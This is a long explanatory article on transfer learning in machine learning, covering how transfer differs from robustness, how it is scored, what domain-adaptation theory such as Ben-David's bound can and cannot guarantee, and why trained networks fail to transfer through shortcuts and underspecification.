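# Transfer of learning in machine learning: why it is hard to achieve, and what measured transfer says about robustness and new tasks

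## What transfer is, how it differs from robustness, and how it is scored

In machine learning, transfer means using what a system learned on one task to improve its performance on another. The earlier task is the source task and the new one is the target task. Suppose a hospital wants software that spots disease in eye scans but has only a thousand scans with a doctor's diagnosis attached, which is very little data for a large neural network. Its engineers take a network that has already learned to sort more than a million ordinary photographs and continue training it on the scans. The training on photographs is called pre-training, and the training on scans is called fine-tuning. Transfer is positive if the network performs better than it would have with the scans alone, zero if it performs the same, and negative if it performs worse.

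The idea of transfer comes from psychology. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise judging the areas of rectangles and found that the skill carried over only partly to other shapes. They concluded that practice in one activity probably improves another only where the two share identical elements. Machine learning researchers adopted the term, and they also ask how much two tasks must have in common for transfer to occur.

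### Domains and tasks

Pan and Yang's *A Survey on Transfer Learning* gives the standard formal definitions. It distinguishes the domain, which is the material a system works on, from the task, which is the question the system has to answer about that material.

A domain D consists of a feature space 𝒳 and a probability distribution P(X). The feature space is the set of all inputs the system could receive (for an image classifier, every possible grid of pixel values of a given size), and the distribution gives how often each input occurs. A task T consists of a label space 𝒴, the set of allowed answers, and a rule that connects inputs to answers. In probabilistic form, the rule is P(Y|X), the probability of each answer given the input. The system has to estimate this rule from examples that include the answers.

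Now take a source domain Dₛ with its task Tₛ, and a target domain Dₜ with its task Tₜ. Transfer learning, on Pan and Yang's definition, aims to improve the learning of the target rule by using knowledge from Dₛ and Tₛ, where Dₛ ≠ Dₜ or Tₛ ≠ Tₜ. If the domains match and the tasks match, the problem is plain machine learning. Source and target can differ in four ways, which Pan and Yang illustrate with software that sorts documents:

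- The documents are in different languages, so 𝒳 differs.
- The documents share a language but cover different topics, so P(X) differs.
- The source sorts documents into two classes and the target into ten, so 𝒴 differs.
- The documents fall into the classes in very different proportions, so P(Y|X) differs.

Outside formal definitions, people use "source task" and "target task" to mean the task and its domain together. This looser usage is harmless and much more convenient.

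The definition does not say what the improvement is measured against. *Trustworthy Transfer Learning* (Wu and He, 2025) measures it against learning from the target domain alone. Transfer is then the difference in performance between two training runs, one that starts from the source and one that doesn't. A high score from the run with the source is not enough to show transfer, because the run without it might have scored just as high or higher. Pan and Yang noted that most researchers worked on what to transfer and how to transfer it, and assumed that source and target were related. They considered when to transfer, and how to avoid negative transfer, an open issue.

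### Fresh photographs, drawings and medical images

ImageNet, a set of about 1.28 million labelled photographs, has long been the usual source dataset for experiments on transfer. An image classifier trained on it can be tested in three quite different ways, which are easy to mix up.

Testing an image classifier on new photographs of the same sort as its training data, with the same labels, measures ordinary generalisation. The domain and the task both match the training data, and the result is the classifier's in-distribution accuracy. Even this test is harder to set up than it sounds. *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Djolonga, Yung and colleagues, 2020) reports that when researchers tried to repeat ImageNet's collection process to gather a new test set, every model's accuracy dropped significantly. Later work attributed the drop to statistical bias in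 the collection.

If a classifier trained on photographs is tested on drawings of the same objects, with no further training, the test measures robustness to distribution shift. A drawn dog is still a dog, so P(Y|X) stays the same, but P(X) changes because the images now contain outlines and flat colour instead of fur and grass. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The robustness score is accuracy on the drawings, which is the probability that the classifier's answer equals the correct label when the input comes from the new distribution. Wu and He also describe label shift, in which each class looks the same but some classes become much more or less common (a test set that is nearly all cats, for example), and concept shift, in which the link between inputs and answers changes.

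If the classifier is trained further on 1,000 labelled medical images, the test measures transfer with adaptation. Both the inputs and the possible answers have changed. However robust the original classifier is, it cannot answer "metastasis", because that is not one of its labels. Somebody has to replace its final layer, which turns the network's internal features into one of the allowed answers, and then train on the new labels.

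Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark*, ran this kind of test on 19 tasks. Each task had 1,000 labelled examples, 800 for training and 200 for choosing the settings. Two of the tasks are medical, one on metastases in microscope images and one on eye disease in photographs of the retina. Networks trained from scratch averaged 42.1% across the 19 tasks, while networks first trained on ImageNet's photographs and labels averaged 65.6%. The gain was largest on everyday photographs and smaller but consistent on medical and satellite images. Zhai and colleagues judged what the networks had learned from ImageNet to be extremely limited for tasks such as counting objects or estimating distance.

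The drawings and the medical images differ in whether the model can be adapted with target data. Under a distribution shift, Djolonga and colleagues explain, adapting the model with data from the new environment is not allowed, so the old and new environments typically have to be more alike. In transfer, the environments usually differ more, but the model gets samples from the new one.

Not everyone separates transfer from robustness. The textbook *Transfer Learning*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, gives the need for robust models as one reason for transfer learning, and Wu and He list out-of-distribution generalisation (the drawings) and fine-tuning (the medical images) as two settings of transfer. Pan and Yang's definition allows this, since a change in P(X) is enough to make a new domain. Domain adaptation, where the system gets inputs from the target but no labels for them, falls between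 the two. Still, it seems better to keep robustness and transfer separate, because researchers can measure whether a network that fine-tunes well on medical images also copes with drawings, and a definition that combined the two would settle that question in advance.

Whether drawings count as a shift depends on the training data. They do for a network trained on ImageNet. CLIP, a model that learns from captioned images in huge web collections, does far better on sketches and paintings than the ImageNet models did, and researchers often assumed that it could generalise to styles outside its training data. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand, trained a classifier to tell natural images from renditions such as sketches, paintings and clip art, and ran it over a public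 collection of about 200 million web images that can be used to train CLIP. At least 7.9% of the collection, some 16 million images, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. When they trained CLIP on 57 million images that were all natural, it did noticeably worse on renditions.

An earlier study removed near-duplicates of the test images from CLIP's training data and found that CLIP still performed well. But it left in other images of the same style. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions. So for CLIP as usually trained, a test on drawings is much more like the test on fresh photographs than it looks. Variety in the training data does seem to help. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that CLIP did better on an unseen style after training on a wider range of other styles,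 although it still did worse than a model that had seen similar samples. Transfer tests can also mislead when the training data overlaps with the test, which is why Zhai and colleagues forbid pre-training on any of their 19 tasks, even on the unlabelled images.

### Scoring transfer to one new task

The simplest score is absolute transfer performance, the accuracy of the pre-trained network on the target task after fine-tuning. This is what the hospital needs if it wants to know whether the software is good enough to use. It is no guide to whether the pre-training helped. For that, Sorkhei, Matsoukas and colleagues (2025), in *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability*, who ran over 42,000 experiments to compare ways of forecasting transfer, use a second score that they take from Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*:

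relative transfer performance = (accuracy when pre-trained − accuracy from scratch) ÷ accuracy when pre-trained

"From scratch" means the same network, trained on the same target data, but starting from random weights.

Suppose a pre-trained network reaches 92% accuracy on an easy task, and the same network trained from scratch reaches 91%. Relative transfer is (92 − 91) ÷ 92, or about 1%. On a harder task, the pre-trained network reaches 70% and the one trained from scratch reaches 40%, so relative transfer is (70 − 40) ÷ 70, or about 43%. Ranking the two pre-trained networks by accuracy would put the 92% one first, even though pre-training barely improved it. Sorkhei and colleagues also subtract relative transfer from 1, which gives the share of the pre-trained network's accuracy that the same network reaches without pre-training. That share is 99% on the easy task and 57% on the hard one.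 They call it the transfer gap, which is slightly confusing because the gap is largest when pre-training helps least.

For pre-training on ImageNet with labels, the averages that Zhai and colleagues report give a relative transfer of (65.6 − 42.1) ÷ 65.6, or about 36%. Their best network pre-trained without labels, which learned to predict how far each picture had been rotated, averaged 59.6%, for a relative transfer of about 29%. They also tried autoencoders, networks that learn to compress images and then rebuild them. These did worse than starting from scratch, so even an ordinary source task can give a negative score.

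The formula isn't symmetric. If the 70 and the 40 are swapped, so that pre-training hurts, the score is −75% rather than −43%. The formula also makes gains near the ceiling look tiny. Going from 91% to 92% removes one error in nine, which might matter quite a bit to a hospital. Finally, it doesn't account for guessing. On a yes-or-no task with evenly balanced answers, a network that has learned nothing still gets about 50%, so even perfect accuracy after pre-training can't push relative transfer much above 50%. The score is still useful, but these limitations are a reason to report the two accuracies next to it.

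The run from scratch deserves at least as much scrutiny as the pre-trained run. Its accuracy depends on the amount of target data, and with enough labels it may well match the pre-trained run, so a relative score applies only to a particular pair of tasks and amount of data. Both runs also have to use the same architecture. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tend to do better on new tasks, which could be due to the weights they learned from ImageNet or to a better architecture. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) tried to separate these explanations by training the same architectures from random weights. The tendency became more variable but persisted (the correlation was 0.55), so some of the apparent transfer in a table of absolute scores probably comes from better architectures.

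We also can't tell from a positive relative score what the network carried over. Neyshabur and colleagues pre-trained on ImageNet, then compared fine-tuning with training from scratch on photographs, clip art, quick doodles and chest X-rays. Photographs gained the most, as expected, but doodles and X-rays gained too. To test how much of the gain came from recognisable shapes, they cut the target images into square blocks and shuffled them. As the blocks got smaller, relative transfer shrank on photographs and clip art but not on doodles. The source can therefore help even without familiar objects to recognise, and Neyshabur and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to low-level statistics, roughly the overall mix of pixel values.

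Their fine-tuned networks also learned much faster than the ones from scratch, in every comparison, and a score based on final accuracy misses that entirely. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns by trial and reward, have scores that capture it. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) describes these:

- Jumpstart is the gain in performance at the very beginning of training on the target.
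- Time to threshold is how much sooner the agent reaches a chosen level of performance.
- Asymptotic performance compares where learners with and without transfer finally settle.
- The total reward ratio compares all the reward the agent collects up to a fixed stopping point, with transfer and without.

*Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds the transfer ratio, which is final performance with transfer divided by final performance without it. For example, scores of 70 with transfer and 40 without give a ratio of 1.75. Research on language models uses the Transferability Index, which is the ratio of gains on other tasks to gains on the task the model trained on.

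Any claim about speed also depends on whether training time on the source tasks is counted. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* distinguishes weak transfer, which ignores that time, from strong transfer, which includes it in the learning curve. Weak transfer is a fair measure for a hospital that downloads a network somebody else has trained. Strong transfer matters to a laboratory that must do the pre-training itself, because a method can do very well on the weak measure and still do poorly once that time is included.

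### Scores for a sequence of tasks

A system that learns many tasks in a row can be affected in both directions, since old tasks may help with new ones and new ones may spoil the old. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, define scores for both. Each time the system finishes a task, they test it on all T tasks, including those it hasn't reached yet. Write R(i, j) for its accuracy on task j just after it has finished training on task i, and b(j) for the accuracy on task j of a network with random weights and no training at all. Then:

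- Average accuracy is the mean of R(T, i) over all the tasks.
- Backward transfer is the mean of R(T, i) − R(i, i) over every task but the last.
- Forward transfer is the mean of R(i−1, i) − b(i) over every task but the first.

Here is a made-up case with three tasks and ten possible answers in each, so that an untrained network gets about 10%.

| Accuracy on | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
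| Before any training | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| After training on task 1 | 90% | 30% | 20% |
| After training on task 2 | 75% | 88% | 35% |
| After training on task 3 | 60% | 80% | 86% |

Average accuracy is the mean of the bottom row, about 75%. Accuracy fell from 90% to 60% on task 1 and from 88% to 80% on task 2, so backward transfer is the mean of −30 and −8, which is −19 points. Just before training on each task began, accuracy was 30% on task 2 and 35% on task 3. These are 20 and 25 points above an untrained network, so forward transfer is their mean, +22.5 points.

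Catastrophic forgetting is large negative backward transfer, meaning that learning something new makes the system much worse at what it learned before. It differs from negative transfer, in which learning from the source makes the system worse at the target.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato measured forgetting on 20 tasks, each using handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. An ordinary network that saw each task's data once ended with an average accuracy of 53% and backward transfer of −8 points. With five passes over each task's data, average accuracy fell to 43% and backward transfer to −40 points. The same network reached 83% in a single pass when the data from all the tasks was shuffled together, so the tasks were not too hard for it. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method stores some examples from old tasks and corrects any update that would raise the error on them. With one pass, it reached 86%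 and backward transfer of +5 points, so learning later tasks slightly improved accuracy on earlier ones.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato measure forward transfer before the system trains on the new task, by comparing it with an untrained network. Relative transfer performance instead compares the system after training with a network that learned the target task from scratch. A system can therefore do well on one measure and badly on the other. A head start of 20 points matters little if a fresh network makes it up within minutes of training, and a network with zero forward transfer may still have features that help once fine-tuning starts.

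Three questions remain. The first is why relative transfer is so often small or negative, even when two tasks look closely related to a person. The second is whether the networks that transfer well to medical images also keep working on drawings. The third is whether a method that takes less work can predict absolute or relative transfer performance, since measuring either one requires training a network on the target task.

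## What theory says about when knowledge can carry over

Most theory of transfer concerns domain adaptation, in which target labels are few or missing. Theorists also assume that the source and target tasks have the same possible answers. For example, a company might train a spam filter on emails that its current users have marked as spam or not spam, then install it for a new user who hasn't marked anything and who receives rather different email. Theorists want to know how often the filter could be wrong for the new user.

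*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) gives the best-known answer, an upper bound on a classifier's error in the target domain. Even a very low bound doesn't show that transfer was positive, because a classifier trained without the source data might do just as well or better.

### The bound and its three terms

Engineers pick their model from some class of models, such as all the networks with a given architecture. For every model h in the class,

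target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Source error is the share of source inputs that h gets wrong. Engineers can estimate it from labelled source examples kept out of training.

The distance d(S, T) measures how much the source inputs differ from the target inputs, counting only differences that matter to models in the class. If two models disagree with each other on 5% of source emails and 15% of target emails, the gap between those rates is 0.10. The half-distance, ½ d(S, T), is the largest such gap for any pair of models in the class. It does not depend on labels, so it can be estimated from unlabelled emails from both groups of users. In practice, researchers train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the classifier does barely better than guessing, the distance is small.

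λ is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single model in the class achieves. A small λ means that at least one model does well on both tasks, although training on the source might not find it. Stavropoulos (2026) points out in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* that λ cannot in general be estimated without target labels, because it includes target error.

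### Two worked cases

Suppose the filter has a source error of 0.05 and the half-distance is 0.10. Suppose also that h*, the model with the lowest combined error, is wrong on 1% of source emails and 1% of target emails, so λ is 0.02.

- On source emails, the filter is wrong 5% of the time and h* is wrong 1% of the time, so they disagree on at most 6%.
- Moving to target emails can raise their disagreement by at most 10 points, to 16%.
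- h* is itself wrong on 1% of target emails, so the filter is wrong on at most 17%.

This matches the formula, since 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.17. The same steps with symbols in place of numbers prove the bound. The filter's actual target error could be much lower than 17%.

In the second case, the new user receives the same kind of email as everyone else but wants exactly the messages that the others marked as spam. Any two models disagree equally often on source and target, so the distance is 0. But a model that is right about a message for the old users is wrong about it for the new one, and vice versa, so every model's source and target errors add up to 1, and λ = 1. For a filter with no source errors, the bound is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, and the filter does get every message wrong for the new user. More unlabelled email would not reveal the problem, because the old and new users receive the same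 kind of email.

Source and target labels are rarely exact opposites, but partial disagreement also raises λ. If the old and new users disagree about 30% of messages, every model is wrong for one group or the other on those messages, so λ is at least 0.30. A model that is perfect on the source would be wrong on 30% of the target.

### What no algorithm can guarantee without target labels

The bound covers any model, including one chosen using only source data. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no algorithm can guarantee good performance on the target when the distance or λ is large, even if it also uses unlabelled target inputs. They considered three assumptions: a small distance, a small λ, and an unchanged label rule, which is the covariate shift of the photographs and drawings. A small distance and a small λ are enough together,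 but an unchanged label rule cannot replace either one.

One of their constructions has a tiny distance and the same label rule for both tasks. It uses 2,000 evenly spaced points on a line, numbered from 0 to 1,999. Source inputs are the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and target inputs are the even-numbered points, all labelled 1, so the rule "even is 1, odd is 0" is correct for both tasks. The models are thresholds, which output 1 below some point and 0 above it. Two thresholds disagree only on the stretch between them, and any stretch contains almost equal shares of the odd and even points, so the half-distance is just 0.001. Yet a threshold that fits the source outputs 0 everywhere and gets essentially the whole target wrong, and λ is 0.999.

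Ben-David, Luu and colleagues extend this to every algorithm by adding a second possible target, with the same even-numbered points all labelled 0. An algorithm without target labels receives identical data in both cases, so it produces the same model. Each of the model's answers is right for one target and wrong for the other. Its errors on the two targets therefore add up to 1, so at least one is 0.5 or more, however much data of the same kind the algorithm receives.

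In their other theorem, λ is small and the distance is large. All the target inputs fall in a region with very little source data, so a model can label them either way while barely increasing its source error. λ is small whichever target labels are correct, and the correct ones can't be determined from the source data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simpler version of this argument. If some target inputs never occur in the source, two target tasks can agree on everything in the source and disagree on those inputs.

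Overlap between source and target only partly solves this. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues note that their examples would show the same thing if every target point had a very small probability in the source, presumably because a sample of ordinary size would almost never contain those points. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* finds that, even when the label rule stays the same, guarantees are impossible without strong prior knowledge or a prohibitively large sample.

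These are worst cases, and some are quite artificial, since spam labels don't alternate between neighbouring messages. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues write that domain adaptation clearly works in practice. These cases rule out a guarantee that assumes an unchanged label rule but makes no assumption about how the labels of similar inputs are related.

### Making source and target look alike inside a network

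Source error and the distance between the source and target distributions can both be estimated without target labels, so many methods train a network to make both small. The early layers learn to turn inputs into features that have the same distribution for source and target, and the later layers learn to predict the source labels from those features. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example where a network achieves both aims perfectly and still mislabels every target example.

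In their example, source inputs are numbers between −1 and 0, and the correct label is 1 above −0.5 and 0 below it. Target inputs are numbers between 1 and 2, and the correct label is 1 below 1.5 and 0 above it. A model that outputs 1 between −0.5 and 1.5, and 0 elsewhere, makes no mistakes on either task, so λ = 0.

Now suppose the network's early layers add 1 to every negative number and subtract 1 from every positive one. The source and target inputs are then both spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the distance between their distributions is 0. But the source input −0.25, whose label is 1, and the target input 1.75, whose label is 0, both become 0.75. The labels conflict in the same way across the whole range from 0 to 1. Any model that uses these features and makes no source errors is therefore wrong on the entire target, and λ rises from 0 to 1.

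Transfer wasn't guaranteed before the change either. The source and target inputs were completely separate, so the half-distance was 1 and the bound was 1. The source data gave no evidence that the label should switch back to 0 at 1.5, but a model could still have got both tasks right. After the change, the bound is still 1, and no model can get both right. Engineers who tracked only source error and distance would see a large improvement. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) similarly argues that removing information to bring two domains closer together can add error that nobody can observe.

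Matching the features also causes errors when some labels are more common in the target than in the source. Suppose half of a hospital's training scans show disease, but only 10% of the scans at a new clinic do. If the features have the same distribution in both places, the network must call the same share of scans diseased in both. A network that makes no errors on the hospital's scans will then call half of the clinic's scans diseased, so at least 40% of its answers there will be wrong.

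Zhao and colleagues proved a general lower bound on the sum of source and target error in such cases, based on a measure of how far apart the label frequencies are. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) restates the bound for the case where features match perfectly and source error is zero. For the hospital, the formula gives a minimum target error of only about 7%, much weaker than the 40% from simple counting, so lower bounds can be loose as well. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on images of digits, target accuracy rose within the first ten training iterations and then gradually fell, while source accuracy kept climbing.

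### A large bound does not prove that transfer will fail

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues give two examples with almost the same bound and opposite results. With round numbers filled in, the source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their labels are 1 below 0.7, 0 between 0.7 and 0.9, and 1 above 0.9. The models are thresholds again, and the best one for the source outputs 1 below 0.7 and 0 above it, so it is wrong only above 0.9. All the target inputs lie between 0.9 and 1. Their labels are all 1 in the first example, which follows the source rule, and all 0 in the second.

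| | Target labels all 1 (same rule) | Target labels all 0 (changed rule) |
|---|---|---|
| Source error | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Half-distance | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| λ | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Bound on target error | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| Actual target error | 1 | 0 |
| Target error after reweighting | 0 | 1 |

Both bounds are useless because they exceed 1, the largest possible error. The source model is wrong on every target input in one example, but right on every target input in the example where the label rule changed, because the new labels happen to match predictions that would have been wrong under the old rule.

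The last row covers reweighting, a popular remedy that gives extra weight in training to the source examples that most resemble target inputs. Reweighting fixes the model if the rule is unchanged but ruins it if the rule has changed, and no algorithm can determine from unlabelled target data which is the case. Stavropoulos adds that choosing weights to shrink the distance can increase λ by any amount, and that the increase would go unnoticed because λ can't be observed.

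Even in friendlier cases, the estimate of the distance from samples makes the bound much looser. The full theorem of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues adds a correction for this:

4 √( (2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) ÷ m )

Here m is the number of unlabelled inputs from each domain, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and v is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the model class is. For a simple class with v = 10, 10,000 inputs from each domain and δ = 0.05, the correction is about 0.57. If the estimated half-distance is 0.10, the bound in the first spam case rises from 0.17 to 0.74. A million inputs from each domain would reduce the correction to about 0.07. Large neural networks have a much higher VC dimension, so their correction alone is usually far above 1.

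The bound still seems useful as a list of what can go wrong: the source model may be poor, the target inputs may be unfamiliar, or the tasks may conflict. But it is bad at forecasting, and a large value is not evidence that a particular transfer will fail.

### Assumptions that rescue transfer, and whether anyone can check them

If source error, distance and λ are all small, the bound guarantees a low target error. Engineers can measure source error and roughly estimate the distance, though computing the distance exactly can take exponential time even for models that separate inputs with a flat boundary (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026, *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*). For λ they have to rely on judgement. If one person could label both sets of emails correctly by the same standard, some good joint rule exists. But the model class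 might not contain that rule, and the network's features might have lost information the rule needs.

An unchanged label rule can also be enough if the inputs overlap heavily. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues prove another bound, which replaces the distance with a much stricter one and λ with the difference between the two label rules. That difference is zero when the rule is unchanged. The stricter distance counts every difference between the input distributions, including those that no model in the class could detect. It takes its maximum value in the example with odd and even points, because no point occurs in both tasks, so the two results are consistent. Nobody can estimate this distance accurately from a finite sample without further assumptions about the distributions.

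Overlap is difficult to check because almost every photograph or email is unique, so engineers have to decide which differences to ignore before they can say whether two sets overlap. It's impossible to check from unlabelled inputs whether the label rule has changed, but background knowledge can help a lot. For example, we know that a drawing of an object should get the same label as a photograph of it. It's much less clear that two people would agree about which newsletters are spam.

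A few target labels improve matters considerably. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues analyse training that minimises a weighted average of the two errors:

α × (target error) + (1 − α) × (source error)

This average differs from the true target error by at most (1 − α)(½ d(S, T) + λ). In the first spam case, the expression in the second bracket is 0.12, so with α = 0.5 the average is off by at most 6 points. In the case with opposite labels, the expression is 1, and the only safe choice is α = 1, which gives the source data no weight. But a high α makes the model depend more on a small target sample. The best weight therefore depends on the distance, the amount of data from each side and the flexibility of the model class. On a real sentiment classification task, intermediate weights did better than source data alone, target data alone and equal weighting of all the examples.

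Target labels also let engineers measure a model's target error directly. With 400 randomly chosen labeled target examples not used in training, they can estimate that error to within about 5 percentage points, 95% of the time. They don't need to know the distance or λ, and they can run the same test on a model trained without the source. For most practical purposes, this test is far more informative than the bound.

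### What theory from 2025 and 2026 has changed

In one line of recent work, an algorithm receives labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs, then either rejects the target or outputs a model with a guarantee. To keep it from rejecting everything, it must accept when the source and target inputs have the same distribution. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gives algorithms of this kind that need no assumptions about the target inputs. When the training inputs are bounded, these algorithms run as fast as the best known methods for learning without a shift.

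The impossibility theorems still hold. In the basic version, theorists assume that a single rule from a known class labels both source and target, which makes λ zero. Without that assumption, the error guarantee includes λ. The user with opposite tastes in spam receives emails identical to the old users', so the algorithm has to accept, even though a filter that suits the old users gets every message wrong for the new one.

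Klivans and colleagues compared algorithms that reject a whole target set with algorithms that reject individual inputs. They proved that an efficient algorithm for rejecting whole sets can be turned into an efficient one for rejecting individual inputs, which seems much harder. Their method divides the inputs into regions, refuses to answer in regions that contain mostly target inputs, and uses the original algorithm's models where it accepts. The equivalence also implies that, without assumptions about the source inputs, an efficient method even for flat-boundary models would require solving a long-standing open problem in learning theory, so one is unlikely to appear soon. Letting the algorithm request labels for source inputs it chooses removes this obstacle for flat-boundary models.

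Stavropoulos tightened the guarantee. Suppose source and target are identical, and the labels are noisy enough that the best model in the class is wrong 5% of the time. The earlier guarantee for algorithms that may reject allows an error of λ plus the best source error. Here λ is 10% because it counts the same 5% twice, so the total is 15% even without any shift. Stavropoulos removes the extra 5% by training for a different objective, which compares the model's answers on target inputs with every candidate model's source error. The remaining 10% is λ, which no method can avoid in the worst case.

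Other theorists have replaced the distance with measures that depend on the labels. *Reweighting for Transfer Classification* (2026) describes one by Hanneke and Kpotufe, the modulus of transfer. It is the highest target error among all models whose source error is within a small margin of the best, minus the best possible target error. In the table of two examples, where both half-distances were 0.90, the modulus for a small margin is 1 when the source model fails and 0 when it succeeds. The modulus separates cases that the distance cannot, but calculating it requires knowing the target labels.

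The results so far cover a source and a target with the same answers, but a hospital that fine-tunes a photograph classifier on eye scans has a target with different answers. *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale* (2026) calls existing domain adaptation theory insufficient for analysing pre-trained models. For a simpler model, a form of linear regression, *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* (2026) shows that under certain conditions, using source and target data together reduces error strictly faster than using either alone. A learner that receives only the pre-trained model, without the source data, can still achieve the best possible rate. This is encouraging for a hospital that downloads a pre-trained network, though deep networks are very different from linear regression.

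For tasks with different answers, Wu and He describe a theory based on task diversity. It assumes that one set of features suits every task, so that only the final layer has to differ. The features a network learns usually fall a little short of the ideal ones. The source tasks are diverse if the shortfall on any target task is at most the average shortfall across the source tasks divided by a number ν, plus a small constant. With an average shortfall of 0.02, ν = 0.5 and a constant of 0.01, the target loses at most 0.05 to imperfect features. If the source tasks all rely on the same few features, ν is tiny and the guarantee is weak. Wu and He also report a proof that pre-training on a single source task with very varied classes reduces the number of target examples needed, which may be part of why ImageNet works well as a source. The hospital can't check the assumption of shared features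 for photographs and eye scans without labelled scans.

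## Why trained networks fail to carry knowledge over

Even when λ is small, training can fail to find the model that does well on both tasks. The network can learn a rule that works only on the source, or it can start with features that suit the target and lose them during fine-tuning. Some of these failures have simple fixes, but others are hard even to detect.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model is meant to be used. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors on the training data, and a shortcut can reduce those errors just as well as a feature that works everywhere.

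*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin lesion classifier that relied strongly on surgical ink markings. Doctors had drawn these around lesions they judged to be cancerous, so the ink was a good sign of cancer in the training images. When a clinic uses the classifier to help make the diagnosis, doctors won't have drawn the markings yet.

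More images of the same kind would not fix this. The doctors may have known things that the images don't show, such as how fast a lesion had grown, so the most accurate classifier for those images has to use the ink. Engineers who know about the problem can crop the ink out. Researchers have also proposed collecting data in several environments and keeping only the relationships that hold in all of them. That helps only if the shortcut varies between environments. If every hospital marks its suspicious lesions, ink will look like a reliable sign everywhere.

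Shortcuts in text are harder to see. D'Amour and colleagues looked for one in BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters. They pre-trained five copies and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to score how similar two sentences are, changing only the random seed, which determines details such as the starting weights. All 100 models did about equally well on the ordinary test, and their scores correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90.

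The researchers then had each model score "a doctor is walking" against "a woman is walking" and against "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. A model that ignores gender should give both pairs the same score on average. The researchers correlated the difference between the two scores with the percentage of women in each profession in the United States. This correlation ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7 across models. So models could learn the shortcut from the training data, but how heavily they relied on it depended partly on the seed.

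A network can also learn to ignore something that the target task needs. For example, a network that has learned to recognise fruit whatever its colour may be a poor starting point for telling ripe fruit from unripe. Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*, studied this by pasting photographs of objects onto natural scenes and then rotating, recolouring or blurring the objects. They pre-trained networks on 30 objects, froze the features and trained a new output layer on 30 other objects.

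Speicher and colleagues compared networks that had seen the target task's kinds of image changes during pre-training with networks that had seen different ones. Whether the changes matched often mattered at least as much as the number of training images, the architecture or which objects the network had learned. Learning to ignore the wrong things could harm transfer. They found similar trends on real images. They froze the pre-trained features to isolate the effect, so ordinary fine-tuning might repair some of the damage.

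### Equal test scores, unequal transfer

The BERT models are an example of underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out source data. One of those models might transfer well, but engineers can't identify it with the usual test.

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the idea with a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is how many people an infected person infects per day and D is how many days they stay infectious. Suppose the observed growth rate is 0.2 per day. Then β = 0.3 with D = 10 fits the data, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2, so early data on infections alone isn't enough to tell which pair is right, however much is collected. But the first pair implies that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second implies less than 5%.

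Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet with different random seeds. Accuracy on the ordinary test set averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Two networks with nearly the same ordinary accuracy could therefore differ by several points on pixelated images, and their ordinary accuracy was of little use in predicting which would do better.

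The networks' scores were closer together on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied positions and settings, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. However, the networks made different mistakes. Any two of them disagreed on an average of 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with about 25% of ImageNet images from the same classes.

The researchers also fine-tuned a larger network, pre-trained on 300 million images, 30 times. Its accuracy on pixelated images was much higher, at 55.5%, and the standard deviation fell to 0.8 points. But on low-contrast images the standard deviation was 1.9 points, more than double that of the smaller networks. Larger-scale pre-training made the network more robust on average, but results still varied by chance between runs.

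D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a network to detect diabetic eye disease, again changing only the random starting weights. The copies' performance varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the ordinary test, and the smaller number of such images was unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the copies gave similarly reliable probabilities of disease for every familiar type of camera, but their reliability clearly differed for the new one. A hospital that tested both only on familiar types of camera would have had no reason to prefer either.

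Linear models have this problem too. The same researchers built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from people's genes. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so each model used a different but almost interchangeable selection of them. The models all performed about equally well on British people, and their performance there was only weakly correlated with their performance on non-British people (a correlation of 0.135).

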